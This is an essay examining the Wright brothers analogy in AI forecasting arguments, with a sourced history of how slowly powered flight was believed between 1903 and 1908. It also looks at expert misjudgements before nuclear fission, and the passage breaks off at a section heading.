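# The Wright brothers comparison and other historical analogies in forecasting when AI will matter

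## What the Wright brothers comparison claims about AI

The Wright brothers comparison is an argument about the future of artificial intelligence based on the early history of powered flight. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on December 17, 1903. Most newspapers ignored the flight, the American public took years to believe in it, and aeroplanes took longer still to change how people travelled. Writers on AI use the story to support three claims, which need different evidence: that a decisive breakthrough may be close, that it has already happened, or that it has happened but its economic effects are still to come.

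### The story as people tell it

Morgan Housel, a partner at the investment firm Collaborative Fund, told one version in *When You Change the World and No One Notices* (2016). He looked through the front pages of The New York Times for the days after the flight and found nothing about the Wrights. He says the paper first mentioned them, in passing, in 1906. He then cites Frederick Lewis Allen, who wrote in 1952 that people around Dayton saw the brothers flying in 1905 and took it for a trick, and that the world believed that they could fly only after experienced reporters went to look in May 1908. Housel concludes that an inventor may transform the world long before anyone else believes it. He urges entrepreneurs and investors to be patient, and he does not mention AI.

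In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, recounts that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought it was too soon to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He thought they were implicitly planning to wait for a sign that AGI was near. He argued that no such sign would come, or at least none clear enough for everyone to act on without fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm gives people in a building that kind of sign.

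The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the story on a page called *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* The page gives Wilbur's estimate as a thousand years, whereas the 2017 essay gives it as fifty. It also cites a New York Times forecast of a million years, printed about two months before the flight. It advises readers to distrust media claims about what AI cannot do soon, adding in parentheses, "It may have already happened!" A 2025 column on AI in the San Mateo Daily Journal also opens with the Wrights' plane, but focuses on the later progress of flight, from 120 feet in 12 seconds at Kitty Hawk to Concorde at 1,350 miles per hour.

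### Four dates and two lags

Words like "noticed" and "arrived" cover events that can lie years or decades apart. At least four dates need separating.

The earliest date is that of the first working demonstration, when a technology first does the job its builders intend, however briefly or badly. Powered flight reached this point on December 17, 1903. Next comes acceptance by specialists, when most people who work on the problem agree that somebody has solved it. This has no single date for the Wrights, but National Geographic's *Avec leur avion, les frères Wright ont changé le monde* reports that one expert buyer, the US Army Signal Corps, agreed in February 1908 to buy an aeroplane if it passed trials of speed, handling and range. Public acceptance of the Wrights' success came no earlier than the reporters' visit in May 1908.

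The last date is when the technology becomes economically significant, meaning that its effect is visible in a stated economic measure, such as a share of national output, productivity growth or the displacement of an older industry. Anyone who gives this date has to name the measure, because the year airlines had taken most passengers from ocean liners may be far from the year aviation first made up one per cent of national output.

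Two intervals follow from these dates. The first, the recognition lag, is the time from the first working demonstration until a stated group accepts that it happened. Suppose a family plants an apple tree behind a high wall and picks its first apple in the third summer. Their neighbour, who believes apples won't grow in that soil, accepts that they do in the fifth summer, when the family hands him a bagful. His recognition lag is two years. If a group hears a report but doesn't believe it, the lag continues. American Heritage said that nobody noticed the 1903 flight, while The Motley Fool's *Why It Feels Like We're Falling Behind* (2015) says a few newspapers reported it but got the facts wrong. Either way, the public did not yet believe that people could fly.

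The impact lag is the time from a technology's first working demonstration until it is economically significant. If the family's yearly spending on fruit first drops noticeably in the tenth summer, the apple tree's impact lag by that measure is seven years, regardless of the neighbour's opinion.

Housel's essay covers both intervals, though its title fits only one. His Wright story is about recognition and covers about four and a half years. To show that flight was important, however, he cites the travel time from New York to Los Angeles, which was four days by train in 1900, 17 hours by air in the 1930s and six hours by 1950. That puts the change roughly three decades or more after Kitty Hawk, and travel times show what an aeroplane could do, not how many people paid to fly in one. Several of his other examples are also about slow use. John Bogle launched the first index fund in 1975, and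 Housel says the idea spread quickly only three decades later. He dates the discovery of photovoltaics to 1876, their commercial sale to the 1950s and their real growth to the late 2000s. Few people bought solar cells for a long time after they went on sale, but Housel does not suggest that anyone thought they were a trick.

The arguments that follow use two more terms. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to learn from. If a builder promises a new kitchen in three weeks, the customer might ask about the last twenty kitchens fitted in the same town. Those twenty kitchens are the reference class. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the class, failures included. If fourteen of the twenty kitchens overran, the base rate of overrunning is 70 per cent. The count must include kitchens that builders abandoned half finished,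 because leaving them out would make overruns look less common than they are.

Anyone who compares AI with the Wrights' aeroplane is proposing a reference class, often with a single member, and other classes are possible. In October 2017, a commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter, replying to a link to Yudkowsky's essay, objected that AI had the opposite history to flight, because people had been calling AI ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. Someone who groups AI with technologies that experts thought distant will start from a different expectation than someone who groups it with technologies that enthusiasts kept promising.

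### The argument from misjudged distance

Yudkowsky's use of the story can be put like this.

The comparison's first premise is that in 1901 Wilbur Wright, who knew as much about the problem as almost anyone, thought powered flight was fifty years away, but the brothers achieved it two years later.

Premise 2: The case is typical. Until very shortly before a breakthrough, even leading experts often cannot tell whether it is close or far.

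Premise 3 is that AI researchers who say AGI is decades away likewise do not see how to build it, and express that as an estimate of how long it will take.

Conclusion: Their saying so is weak evidence that AGI is decades away.

Yudkowsky argues that a forecast of "decades" feels the same to the person making it whether the breakthrough is near or decades away. He does not treat experts' belief that AGI is far off as evidence that it is near, and he grants that people who said "decades" when flight really was decades off were right. He adds that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the people with the most knowledge, so a researcher with average knowledge of the field should not judge the timing by how hard the problem seems to them.

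If the argument is sound, experts' estimates two years before a breakthrough should look much like their estimates thirty years before it. Researchers outside the leading AI project should keep giving long and widely varying estimates until shortly before AGI arrives, and the people who see it coming, if any, should mostly be inside that project. Confident forecasts of the date should be unreliable more than a year or two ahead, which is roughly the limit Yudkowsky gives. The argument supports wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive rather than a particular date, and his essay uses it as a reason to begin safety work now.

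### The argument from unnoticed success

Housel's version, once someone applies it to AI, starts from a later point in the story.

Premise 1: The Wrights flew in 1903, and the public did not accept it until 1908.

The second premise is that the delay had a general cause: people who are sure something is impossible explain away evidence that someone has done it.

Premise 3: Many people are sure in this way that machines cannot think or reason as humans do.

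Conclusion: AI may already have done the decisive thing, and the fact that most people do not believe it is little evidence against it.

The novelist Robin Sloan makes the same kind of claim without mentioning the Wrights. In *Winter Garden* he dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers published the paper that introduced GPT-3. By his account, this language model beat specially trained models across a wide range of language tasks. He likes the idea that the world passed the threshold years ago, "like crossing into another state without noticing the sign". On January 7, 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted another passage by Sloan on his blog, in which Sloan declares that AGI is here and that nobody will ever know exactly when it arrived.

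The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book alleges a smaller lag. It says AI systems could often identify sarcasm and irony by late 2024, but in May 2025 The New York Times was still repeating a claim that no hard evidence showed current technology doing even some of the simpler things a brain does. This lag is only months long and concerns one newspaper and one ability.

If the comparison is sound, people should later be able to point to a dated demonstration and a test that it passed. Specialists should accept the event before the public does, and both should afterwards backdate it, as everyone now backdates flight to 1903. This would probably be harder to check for AI than for flight. Housel remarks that a lay person could instantly grasp what the Wrights had done, since anyone could see whether a man left the ground and stayed up. Sloan's threshold for AI is generality, and he expects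 people to keep debating which company's model crossed it first.

### The argument from crude beginnings

The remaining argument takes the flight as known and accepted and asks what the machine was good for.

Premise 1: The Flyer of 1903 was useless as transport. Its best flight that day covered 852 feet.

Premise 2: It worked on a principle that engineers could improve, and its successors changed war and travel.

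Premise 3: Present AI is similarly limited, and it too works on a principle that engineers can improve.

Conclusion: Later versions of AI will be economically significant, even if present ones are not.

The forum post *ChatGPT is our Wright Brothers moment* gives this argument a timetable. It claims that within two decades of Kitty Hawk, aeroplanes were a decisive advantage in war, were changing the delivery of goods and had begun to carry passengers as a luxury service. It likens ChatGPT to the Wrights' Flyer and raises the question of what the equivalents of the jet engine and air traffic control will be. Two decades from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is 2042. Readers of the post suggested GPT-3 and GPT-2 as alternative equivalents of the Flyer, which would make the date two or three years earlier.

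The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans explained what that premise requires in *Not even wrong* (2020). He compares the Flyer with the Bell Rocket Belt, a device that strapped to a person's back and flew for 21 seconds. Both were expensive toys. Nothing in principle stopped the Flyer from getting much better, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel by aeroplane six years later. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so the wearer would have had to carry nearly two tonnes of it to fly for half an hour, and people could work that out in 1962. Evans therefore asks for a roadmap, meaning a visible route from the toy to at least the next useful version. He also allows that a roadmap can end early, and in 2020 he thought this might have happened to self-driving cars.

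Evans's version of the argument predicts that AI systems will improve in ways that engineers can name beforehand, and that the intermediate versions will find their own users, as the aeroplanes between the Flyer and the airliner did. It also predicts that some economic measure will eventually change. If performance kept rising for two decades and no such measure changed, the argument would have failed.

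### Belief and economic effect

The three arguments put AI at different points in the Wrights' lives. Yudkowsky, writing in 2017, put it still in 1901. Sloan puts it in 1905, when the machine was circling over Dayton and the neighbours were unimpressed. The forum post puts it in 1904 and treats the 1920s as the period that matters. A writer can hold more than one of these positions only by meaning a different achievement each time, and writers do slide between them. Yudkowsky also makes the argument from unnoticed success when he remarks that people sometimes say "fifty years" while the Flyer is already in the air somewhere out of their sight. Housel's path for big breakthroughs makes disbelief, crudeness and slow adoption stages of one process, in which nobody has heard of the inventor at first, people then see the invention as a toy, and eventually they can't imagine life without it.

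The argument from misjudged distance concerns what people believe before the first working demonstration, and the argument from unnoticed success concerns what they believe after it. Even if both are sound, an investor who wants to know in what year AI will show up in national productivity figures learns from them only that expert forecasts of AGI are unreliable and that public disbelief is a poor guide. Only the argument from crude beginnings has a conclusion about an economic event. To get a date from it, a forecaster must decide which AI system counts as the Flyer, choose an economic measure, and find out how long the impact lag has been for technologies in the same reference class.

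## How unnoticed the Wright brothers' flights were, 1903 to 1908

The argument from unnoticed success depends on a long gap between flight and acceptance. There was such a gap for the general public, but some people noticed much sooner. Five local men watched the flight, a rival inventor tried to claim a share of it nine days later, and within a year a British officer had come to Ohio to discuss buying the machine. The recognition lag should therefore be measured separately for each group.

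### Predictions from 1901 to 1903

The evidence for Wilbur's "fifty years" remark is his own memory of it seven years later. Aviation Quotations, an online collection, traces it to his speech in Paris on November 5, 1908, when the Aéro-Club de France awarded him its gold medal. In the same speech he said that he had avoided making predictions ever since. A Mississippi State University page on the 1901 glider quotes a milder version, in which men would fly some day but not within the brothers' lifetime. The page adds that Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, which explains why Yudkowsky's essay and the supplement to his book give different numbers. Wilbur is discouraged in 1901 in all three versions, but the numbers don't deserve much weight because they are all recollections.

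Wilbur had a particular reason to be discouraged. The glider of 1900 had produced much less lift than the brothers expected, and the larger one of 1901 did worse. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Wright Brothers Took Flight*, a widely accepted figure for air pressure was wrong and had thrown off their calculations. They corrected it in autumn 1901 by testing up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and by December 1902 they were planning a powered machine. So Wilbur is a fair example of an expert misjudging how far off a breakthrough was, but his pessimism probably lasted only months and ended well before the first powered flight.

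The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in McClure's Magazine in September 1901 that carrying even one man through the air at will would require a new metal or a new force. He was still doubtful when he wrote in The Independent in October 1903.

The New York Times editorial that said flight might be a million years away appeared on October 9, 1903. Wikipedia's *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* places it two days after Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed to launch an aeroplane he had built largely with public money. Funnell (2025), in *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years*, quotes the editorial's reasoning. If nature needed a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, or ten thousand for a bird that started with none, then mathematicians and mechanics might manage a flying machine in one to ten million years. The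 writer was mocking Langley and did not base the arithmetic on the state of engineering. The editorial held up rather well as a judgement of Langley's machine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chronology* records that his second and last trial ended in a wreck at launching on December 8, nine days before the Wrights flew.

### The flights and their durations

Arthur Renstrom, a reference librarian, compiled a detailed log of the brothers' flights from their papers in the Library of Congress. The figures below for 1903 to 1905 come from Renstrom's *Wilbur & Orville Wright* (2003), and those for 1908 come from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*.

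| Date | Place | Flight | Duration | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 1903 | Kitty Hawk | First of four | 12 s | 120 ft |
| December 17, 1903 | Kitty Hawk | Longest of four | 59 s | 852 ft |
| November 9, 1904 | Huffman Prairie, near Dayton | Longest of the year | 5 min 4 s | 2¾ miles |
| October 5, 1905 | Huffman Prairie | Longest of the year | 39 min 24 s | 24⅕ miles |
| August 8, 1908 | Le Mans, France | First in Europe | 1 min 45 s | not given |
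| September 12, 1908 | Fort Myer, Virginia | Orville's longest of the year | 1 h 14 min 20 s | 71 circuits |
| September 21, 1908 | Near Le Mans | World record | 1 h 31 min 26 s | 66.6 km |
| December 18, 1908 | Near Le Mans | World record | 1 h 54 min | 99.8 km |

Smithsonian magazine gives the same 59 seconds for 1903 and 39 minutes for 1905. In 1904 the brothers made 105 starts and spent 49 minutes in the air altogether.

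The lags below run from December 1903. The machine the Wrights flew that month went only in straight lines, and a gust wrecked it on the day it succeeded. Someone who thinks the real achievement was an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up until its fuel ran out would start in October 1905 instead, which would shorten every lag by almost 22 months.

Wilbur needed little flying to persuade France once he had a French audience. His first flight at Le Mans was less than a twentieth as long as the one he had made near Dayton almost three years earlier.

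### Neighbours

Three of the five witnesses at Kitty Hawk came from the local lifesaving station, and one of them, John Daniels, took the famous photograph of the first flight.

In 1904 the brothers moved their experiments to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture beside an electric railway, eight miles from Dayton. They timed their flights for when no railway cars were in sight. But the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* quotes Wilbur admitting that the neighbours saw every flight. Amos Stauffer, a tenant farmer, was cutting corn there on October 5, 1905, when the machine took off. He told his helper that "the boys are at it again" and walked to the fence to watch. Two boys sitting on a wagon marked each of the 29 circuits on its floor.

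Some people knew about the machine but weren't much impressed. The Beards, who lived nearest the field, were more amazed by a visitor who had driven 175 miles by car to see the flights than by the flights themselves. Luther Beard, a part-time teacher who often met the brothers on the trolley, felt sorry for them. In a recollection quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, he called them decent young men wasting their time on "that ridiculous flying machine".

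Even so, this differs considerably from Frederick Lewis Allen's account, which Housel repeats, that people around Dayton thought the flights were a trick. The farmers who watched from the fence were willing to vouch for the flights to strangers. In the first week of October 1905, the Dayton Daily News reported that the Wrights were making sensational flights every day, and so many uninvited spectators came that the brothers stopped flying until the crowds thinned. Dayton as a town therefore noticed the flights at most about 22 months after the first one.

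### Other experimenters

Octave Chanute, a civil engineer who had written the first technical survey of attempts to fly, had corresponded with Wilbur since 1900. The brothers' sister Katharine telegraphed him news of the flights on the evening of December 17. By January 22 he was in Dayton urging the brothers to exhibit the machine at the St. Louis world's fair. In May 1905 he congratulated them on having a practical machine ready for use in war (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, 1905).

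Augustus Herring, who had tested gliders at the Wrights' camp in 1902, wrote to the brothers nine days after the flight to propose a three-way partnership. He claimed that he too had solved the problem of powered flight and that he had rights in the design. The brothers thought it a swindle and did not answer. Herring would hardly have claimed a share in an invention he thought imaginary, so he took at most nine days to believe that they had flown.

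Other specialists had been paying attention too. Langley wrote to the Wrights in October 1902 to ask about their curved wings, and the Smithsonian reprinted Wilbur's lecture on gliding seven weeks before the powered flight. *Wrong about the Wright brothers* (2020), a blog post, uses facts like these to argue, against the popular story, that the brothers were neither unknowns nor long shots to anyone who seriously followed heavier-than-air flight.

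Organised groups took longer than individuals to acknowledge the flights. In November 1905 Charles Manly, who had piloted Langley's failed machine, told the Aero Club in New York that the Wrights could control their machine in all kinds of weather. Renstrom thinks Manly had probably seen it fly in October. An English enthusiast, Patrick Alexander, read a letter from the brothers to the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain on December 15, according to *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906). Three weeks later *The Automotor Journal* (1906) treated the flights as accomplished and discussed how the brothers had made them. On March 10, 1906, the Aero Club of America passed a resolution congratulating them on a "successful, man-carrying dynamic flying machine". The resolution came nearly 27 months after the Kitty Hawk flights, but only five months after the 39-minute flight.

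Continental Europe remained skeptical. On November 30, 1905, the Paris sports paper L'Auto printed the Wrights' account of that year's flights, which caused a sensation. Frank Lahm, an American balloonist living in Paris, cabled his brother-in-law in Ohio, Henry Weaver, to find out whether it was true. Weaver went to Dayton, questioned the brothers and several witnesses, and cabled back "Claims fully verified" on December 3. Lahm read Weaver's full report to a committee of the Aéro-Club de France on December 29, and the members argued about whether to believe it. The leading German aeronautical journal called the flights an American bluff.

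In *Wilbur Wright*, a visitor to Le Mans in August 1908 recalls going to see what "I, like others, had hitherto doubted". Such people came to believe in the Wrights' flights about four years and eight months after the first one. Peter Jakab, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, told Smithsonian magazine that failed imitations were partly to blame for the doubt. Europeans built machines from incomplete descriptions of the Wrights' design, and when these did not fly, concluded that the Wrights had not flown either.

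*The Decade After* notes that rival builders could read the Wrights' published patents but did not fully understand three-axis control (the pilot's control of pitch, roll and yaw) until they saw the demonstrations of 1908.

### Newspapers

Newspapers misreported the first flight more than they ignored it. On the evening of December 17, the Wrights' older brother Lorin took the news to Frank Tunison, the Associated Press representative in Dayton. A telegraph error had changed the time of the longest flight to 57 seconds, and Tunison replied that 57 minutes might have been worth a story.

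The telegraph operator at Kitty Hawk leaked the news to a young reporter, Harry Moore, against the brothers' wishes. Moore knew little beyond the contents of the telegram, and he made up the rest for the Norfolk Virginian-Pilot. In his story, the machine flew three miles over sand hills and waves, with one propeller underneath to lift it and a second to push it. The paper offered the story to 21 other papers, and five ordered it. The New York American and the Cincinnati Enquirer ran it at once, two more delayed, and the fifth never printed it. The Dayton Daily News and the Dayton Journal had accurate reports, but few people outside Dayton would have read them.

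The brothers issued a correction through the Associated Press, and many papers carried it on January 6, 1904. In May they invited reporters to Huffman Prairie. On the first day the wind died and the engine misfired, and the machine slid off the end of its track into the grass. Rain prevented any attempt two days later. On May 26 the machine flew about 25 feet in front of two or three witnesses.

Amos Root, who published a beekeepers' magazine called Gleanings in Bee Culture, drove the 175 miles to check rumours of the flights. On September 20, 1904, he watched Wilbur fly the first complete circle in an aeroplane, and on January 1, 1905, he printed the first eyewitness report of powered flight. He told his readers to imagine a locomotive with white wings climbing through the air towards them. An accurate account was in print within 13 months of Kitty Hawk, but in a magazine that investors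 and generals were unlikely to read.

The large newspapers covered the Wrights only after the uproar in Paris. On January 7, 1906, The New York Times published a report of the 1905 flights taken from Root's magazine, which fits Housel's finding that the paper first mentioned the brothers in 1906. A month later the New York Herald declared that they were "either fliers or liars", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The Airplane Changed Our Idea of the World*. The Herald sent its own correspondent to watch the flights of May 1908, nearly four and a half years after the first flight.

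### Scientific American

Scientific American is the sceptical source that writers on the subject quote most often, but the doubts it published were narrower and briefer than the quotation suggests. The magazine described the brothers' gliding experiments in 1902. In June 1904 it mentioned in passing that their machine had "made a successful flight at Kitty Hawk, N.C., last December", so it acknowledged the 1903 flight within about six months. However, when Root offered the magazine his article free to reprint, the editor declined.

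The magazine's doubts were about the far larger claim of 1905. Its article *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* responded to a French report of a letter in which the brothers described flights of up to 38 kilometres. Smithsonian magazine dates the article to January 1905, but the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography* gives January 13, 1906. The later date must be right, since the article discusses flights made in the autumn of 1905. The writer pointed out that Langley's model had never flown more than a mile. He found it odd that alert American newspapers had missed such sensational performances, and he wanted more information before relying on the French reports.

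In March 1906, the brothers gave the Aero Club of America the names of 17 witnesses. The editor of Scientific American sent each of them a list of questions, and eleven replied. The magazine's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), published on April 7, announced that the Wrights had "already solved the problem of the century". It said many people had doubted the flights because they found it incredible that anyone could fly for nearly six months near a large city without the fact becoming generally known. The article appeared twelve weeks after the magazine's earlier one, and six months after Wilbur made the 39-minute flight that the magazine now accepted.

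On May 23, 1908, after reporters had watched the brothers fly again, the magazine wrote that there could be "no further doubt" of their ability, so some of its readers must still have had doubts.

### The US Army and foreign governments

The popular story fits the US War Department best, though the Army cannot be blamed for the first year, because the brothers had not yet made it an offer. On January 18, 1905, they wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, describing 105 flights, two of them five minutes long, and proposing either to supply machines or to sell what they knew. Nevin had promised to pass the letter to the Secretary of War, but he was ill when it arrived, and an aide simply forwarded it. It ended up with the Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which dealt with inventions.

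The Board replied that it could not fund experiments, and that the Wrights' machine had evidently "not yet been brought to the stage of practical operation". The Wrights had not asked for money, and Chanute could not understand how anyone had read their letter as a request for it. Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, a biography that takes the brothers' side, prints the whole correspondence and suggests that the Board used stock paragraphs it kept for cranks.

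He persuaded them to try again. On October 9, 1905, they offered the Army a machine that it would not have to accept until the machine had flown at least 25 miles at 30 miles an hour. The Board opened its reply with the same paragraph about financial assistance and asked for drawings. The brothers wrote back that they wanted no assistance, offered proof whenever the Board wished, and asked what the machine would have to do in a trial. On October 24, 19 days after Wilbur had flown 24 miles, the Board resolved not to set any requirements until somebody had produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

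Godfrey Cabot, a Boston businessman, had recommended the invention to a senator within two weeks of the first flights at Kitty Hawk. In 1906 he showed the Aero Club's bulletin on the 1905 flights to the Board's new president, General William Crozier, who said he would welcome a proposal and might send someone to Dayton. Crozier sent nobody, and the brothers, tired of rebuffs, would not make the first move. Serious bargaining began only in May 1907, after President Roosevelt's office passed on a clipping from Scientific American. The Wrights asked for $100,000, which the Board did not have, and then lowered their price to $25,000. The Army signed the contract on February 10, 1908.

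The War Department signed a contract with the Wrights about four years and two months after Kitty Hawk, and three years after their first offer. The Army could sign without being fully convinced, because it would pay only after successful trials. On September 9, 1908, the Secretary of War watched Orville fly at Fort Myer, and Orville stayed in the air for more than an hour that day.

The British believed the Wrights sooner but were no quicker to buy an aeroplane from them. Lieutenant Colonel John Capper, who worked on military aeronautics, visited Dayton in October 1904, ten months after the first flights at Kitty Hawk. The brothers showed him photographs instead of the machine, and he went home convinced. They then offered the War Office an aeroplane at £500 for each mile it covered in its best trial flight. Capper's superior wanted a range of 50 miles, which would cost £25,000. That was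 more than he could spend, so he passed the offer to a committee. The committee wanted Colonel Hubert Foster, the British military attaché in Washington, to see a flight first, but he spent the next eight months in Mexico.

When the British military attaché wrote to the Wrights in November 1905 asking to see a flight, the flying season was over. The brothers suggested that he interview witnesses. He answered that the War Office already had many descriptions of flights from people who claimed to have seen them. The Wrights refused to fly for a customer who had not signed a contract, and the British would not sign without seeing a flight. The British declined to buy in December 1906.

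French buyers were the first to put money down. On December 30, 1905, a syndicate signed an option to buy an aeroplane for the French Army for a million francs, and it deposited 25,000 francs in February. The War Ministry sent a commission to Dayton in March to renegotiate the terms, but the two sides failed to agree and the option lapsed. The buyers had the safeguard of a trial flight, but they still took the Wrights' claim seriously enough to risk money on it about two years after the first flights. Much of the French aeronautical world was still calling the Wrights frauds in 1908.

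### The public in 1908

The brothers returned to Kitty Hawk in the spring of 1908 to practise for the Army trials. The Virginian-Pilot was again the first to report, with a made-up story of a flight ten miles out to sea, published before the machine had left the ground. Correspondents from New York and London papers came to check the story, and a group of them watched from a distance during the 22 flights of May 6 to 14. Collier's Weekly published an illustrated report on May 30.

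Most people came to believe the Wrights could fly when the brothers flew in public in 1908. A large crowd saw Wilbur fly at Le Mans on August 8, and three days later a reporter for Le Figaro exclaimed that there was no doubt the brothers had "well and truly flown". In September an estimated 5,000 people came on a single day, though engine trouble kept the machine on the ground. Wilbur wrote to his brother that a world that had doubted they could do anything was now ready to believe they could do everything. Public belief lagged the first flight, in December 1903, by four years and five months if one counts to the reporters' visit, or by nearly four years and eight months if one counts to Le Mans.

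### Why belief took so long

The brothers caused much of the delay themselves, although Orville's telegram from Kitty Hawk had asked his father to inform the press. Their patent attorney, Henry Toulmin, then advised them to keep quiet about the details of the machine, and after the embarrassment of May 1904 they stopped inviting reporters. In December 1905 Wilbur was hoping to sell the invention "as a strict secret" (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1905), and he favoured suppressing the War Department's letters altogether.

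The Wright brothers also did not fly between October 16, 1905, and May 6, 1908. People in Paris were arguing about them during those years, and nobody who doubted their claims could go to Ohio and watch a flight. Patent protection explains only part of this pause, because they received their US patent in May 1906 and did not fly again for almost two more years. They gave another reason in November 1906, when they announced that public tests would endanger the sale of the machine.

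False reports made matters worse. Besides Moore's story of a three-mile flight, the Independent magazine printed an account in February 1904 under Wilbur's forged signature and had to retract it. A writer for L'Auto visited Dayton in December 1905 and published a series of articles that the brothers denounced as false. The Ordnance Board and the War Office also had files of earlier claims by inventors of flying machines, and as far as their officials knew, none had succeeded. An official had good reason to doubt another such letter, and erred only when he turned down a free trial.

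How much Langley's failure contributed is harder to judge. He had the Smithsonian's prestige and War Department money behind him, and two bicycle makers from Ohio were claiming to have succeeded within days of his final crash. Wilbur seems to have thought it mattered, since in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* he supposed that the government had decided "to spend no more money on flying machines" until somebody had proved their use abroad. The Board's persistent belief that the Wrights were asking for a grant fits the same explanation, but the Board never mentioned Langley in its replies.

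The flights themselves were also modest. Newspaper readers in 1903 had heard of airships that flew for miles, and few knew why 12 seconds in a heavier-than-air machine was a different kind of achievement. Tunison's indifference was ignorant, but it did not come from a belief that flight was impossible.

American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* describes the brothers as "still unknown to press and public" when they stopped flying in October 1905. This is wrong about the press, and by then more spectators were coming from their home town than the brothers wanted. *Wrong about the Wright brothers* is more accurate in calling the scepticism of early 1906 justified and short-lived, at least among American specialists. That judgement is too generous to the Europeans, some of whom had Weaver's verification in December 1905 and were still unconvinced in the summer of 1908.

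The Ordnance Board in October 1905 and Weaver's doubters in Paris came close to explaining the evidence away, as the argument from unnoticed success supposes people did. Most of the others had little evidence because the Wrights were withholding it, and they usually changed their minds within weeks of seeing some. The four and a half years are therefore a poor guide to how long people would overlook an invention whose makers demonstrated it openly.

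## Experts who misjudged a breakthrough shortly before or after it happened

Yudkowsky's argument from misjudged distance rests on the claim, in his 2017 essay, that five years before a key technology arrives, it very often still seems decades away to the public, to scientists outside the leading group, and even to the scientists inside it. His two main examples are nuclear energy and Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was "fifty years" away.

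The part about insiders matters most, because if only the public misjudged breakthroughs, anyone who wanted to know how close AGI was could ask the people building it. "Very often" matters too, because two examples can't show how often these misjudgments happen. We can check each group separately against the nuclear record, since scientists argued in public about atomic energy for some forty years before anyone released it on a large scale.

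### Rutherford, Szilard and the years before fission

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, made the best-known sceptical remark about atomic energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as telling the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Reports of the speech left out that condition. Nature's version, which the physics blog Backreaction (2011) reproduces, called such expectations "the merest moonshine". *Marsh of Science* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand's Evening Star, had him saying that experiments had already disproved the hope.

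With the condition restored, he was right. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. If every proton carried one million electron volts, the experimenters spent roughly six million times as much energy as they released. Ernest Lawrence in California called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", but usable nuclear energy eventually came from a different process.

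In January 1936, Rutherford told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities for releasing nuclear energy, if they could be produced in quantity using little energy. The same month, Niels Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the practical use of nuclear energy seemed remoter the more physicists learned.

The first reactor ran on December 2, 1942, so Yudkowsky's five-year mark falls in December 1937. Bohr's lecture is good evidence that one of the best-informed people alive thought the goal was distant around then. But insiders disagreed. Lev Landau remarked in 1934 that physicists would be "all set" if somebody found a neutron reaction that released more neutrons, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions at the 1935 Nobel ceremonies.

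Rutherford's remark irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London. By his own account, Szilard was crossing a street in 1933 when he realized that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, every reaction could set off two more. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He told a friend that Rutherford threw him out when he brought him an early scheme.

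On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein went through Szilard's patent and found that most of it describes a device that would not work. The design relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist, and one of its proposed beryllium reactions would have absorbed energy rather than released it. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, and Wellerstein thinks a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the scheme.

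Szilard eventually lost hope himself. After his experiments with indium failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on December 21, 1938, to withdraw the patent. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons had produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy, which meant that uranium nuclei had split. Szilard cancelled his letter a month later. He is a better example for Yudkowsky than Rutherford is, because Szilard had thought harder about chain reactions than anyone else and still gave up on them just under four years before the first reactor.

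Physicists had by then been splitting uranium for more than four years without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons in 1934, and leading radiochemists in Berlin and Paris later mistook many of the products for new elements heavier than uranium. Badash and colleagues trace the surprise to a shared assumption that a nucleus would not break into large fragments, since nobody had ever seen one lose anything larger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons). The optimists had missed fission too, because their forecasts assumed more efficient versions of known processes. This case supports the argument from unnoticed success better than Kitty Hawk does, because the experimenters themselves did not notice what they had done.

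### Fermi's ten per cent

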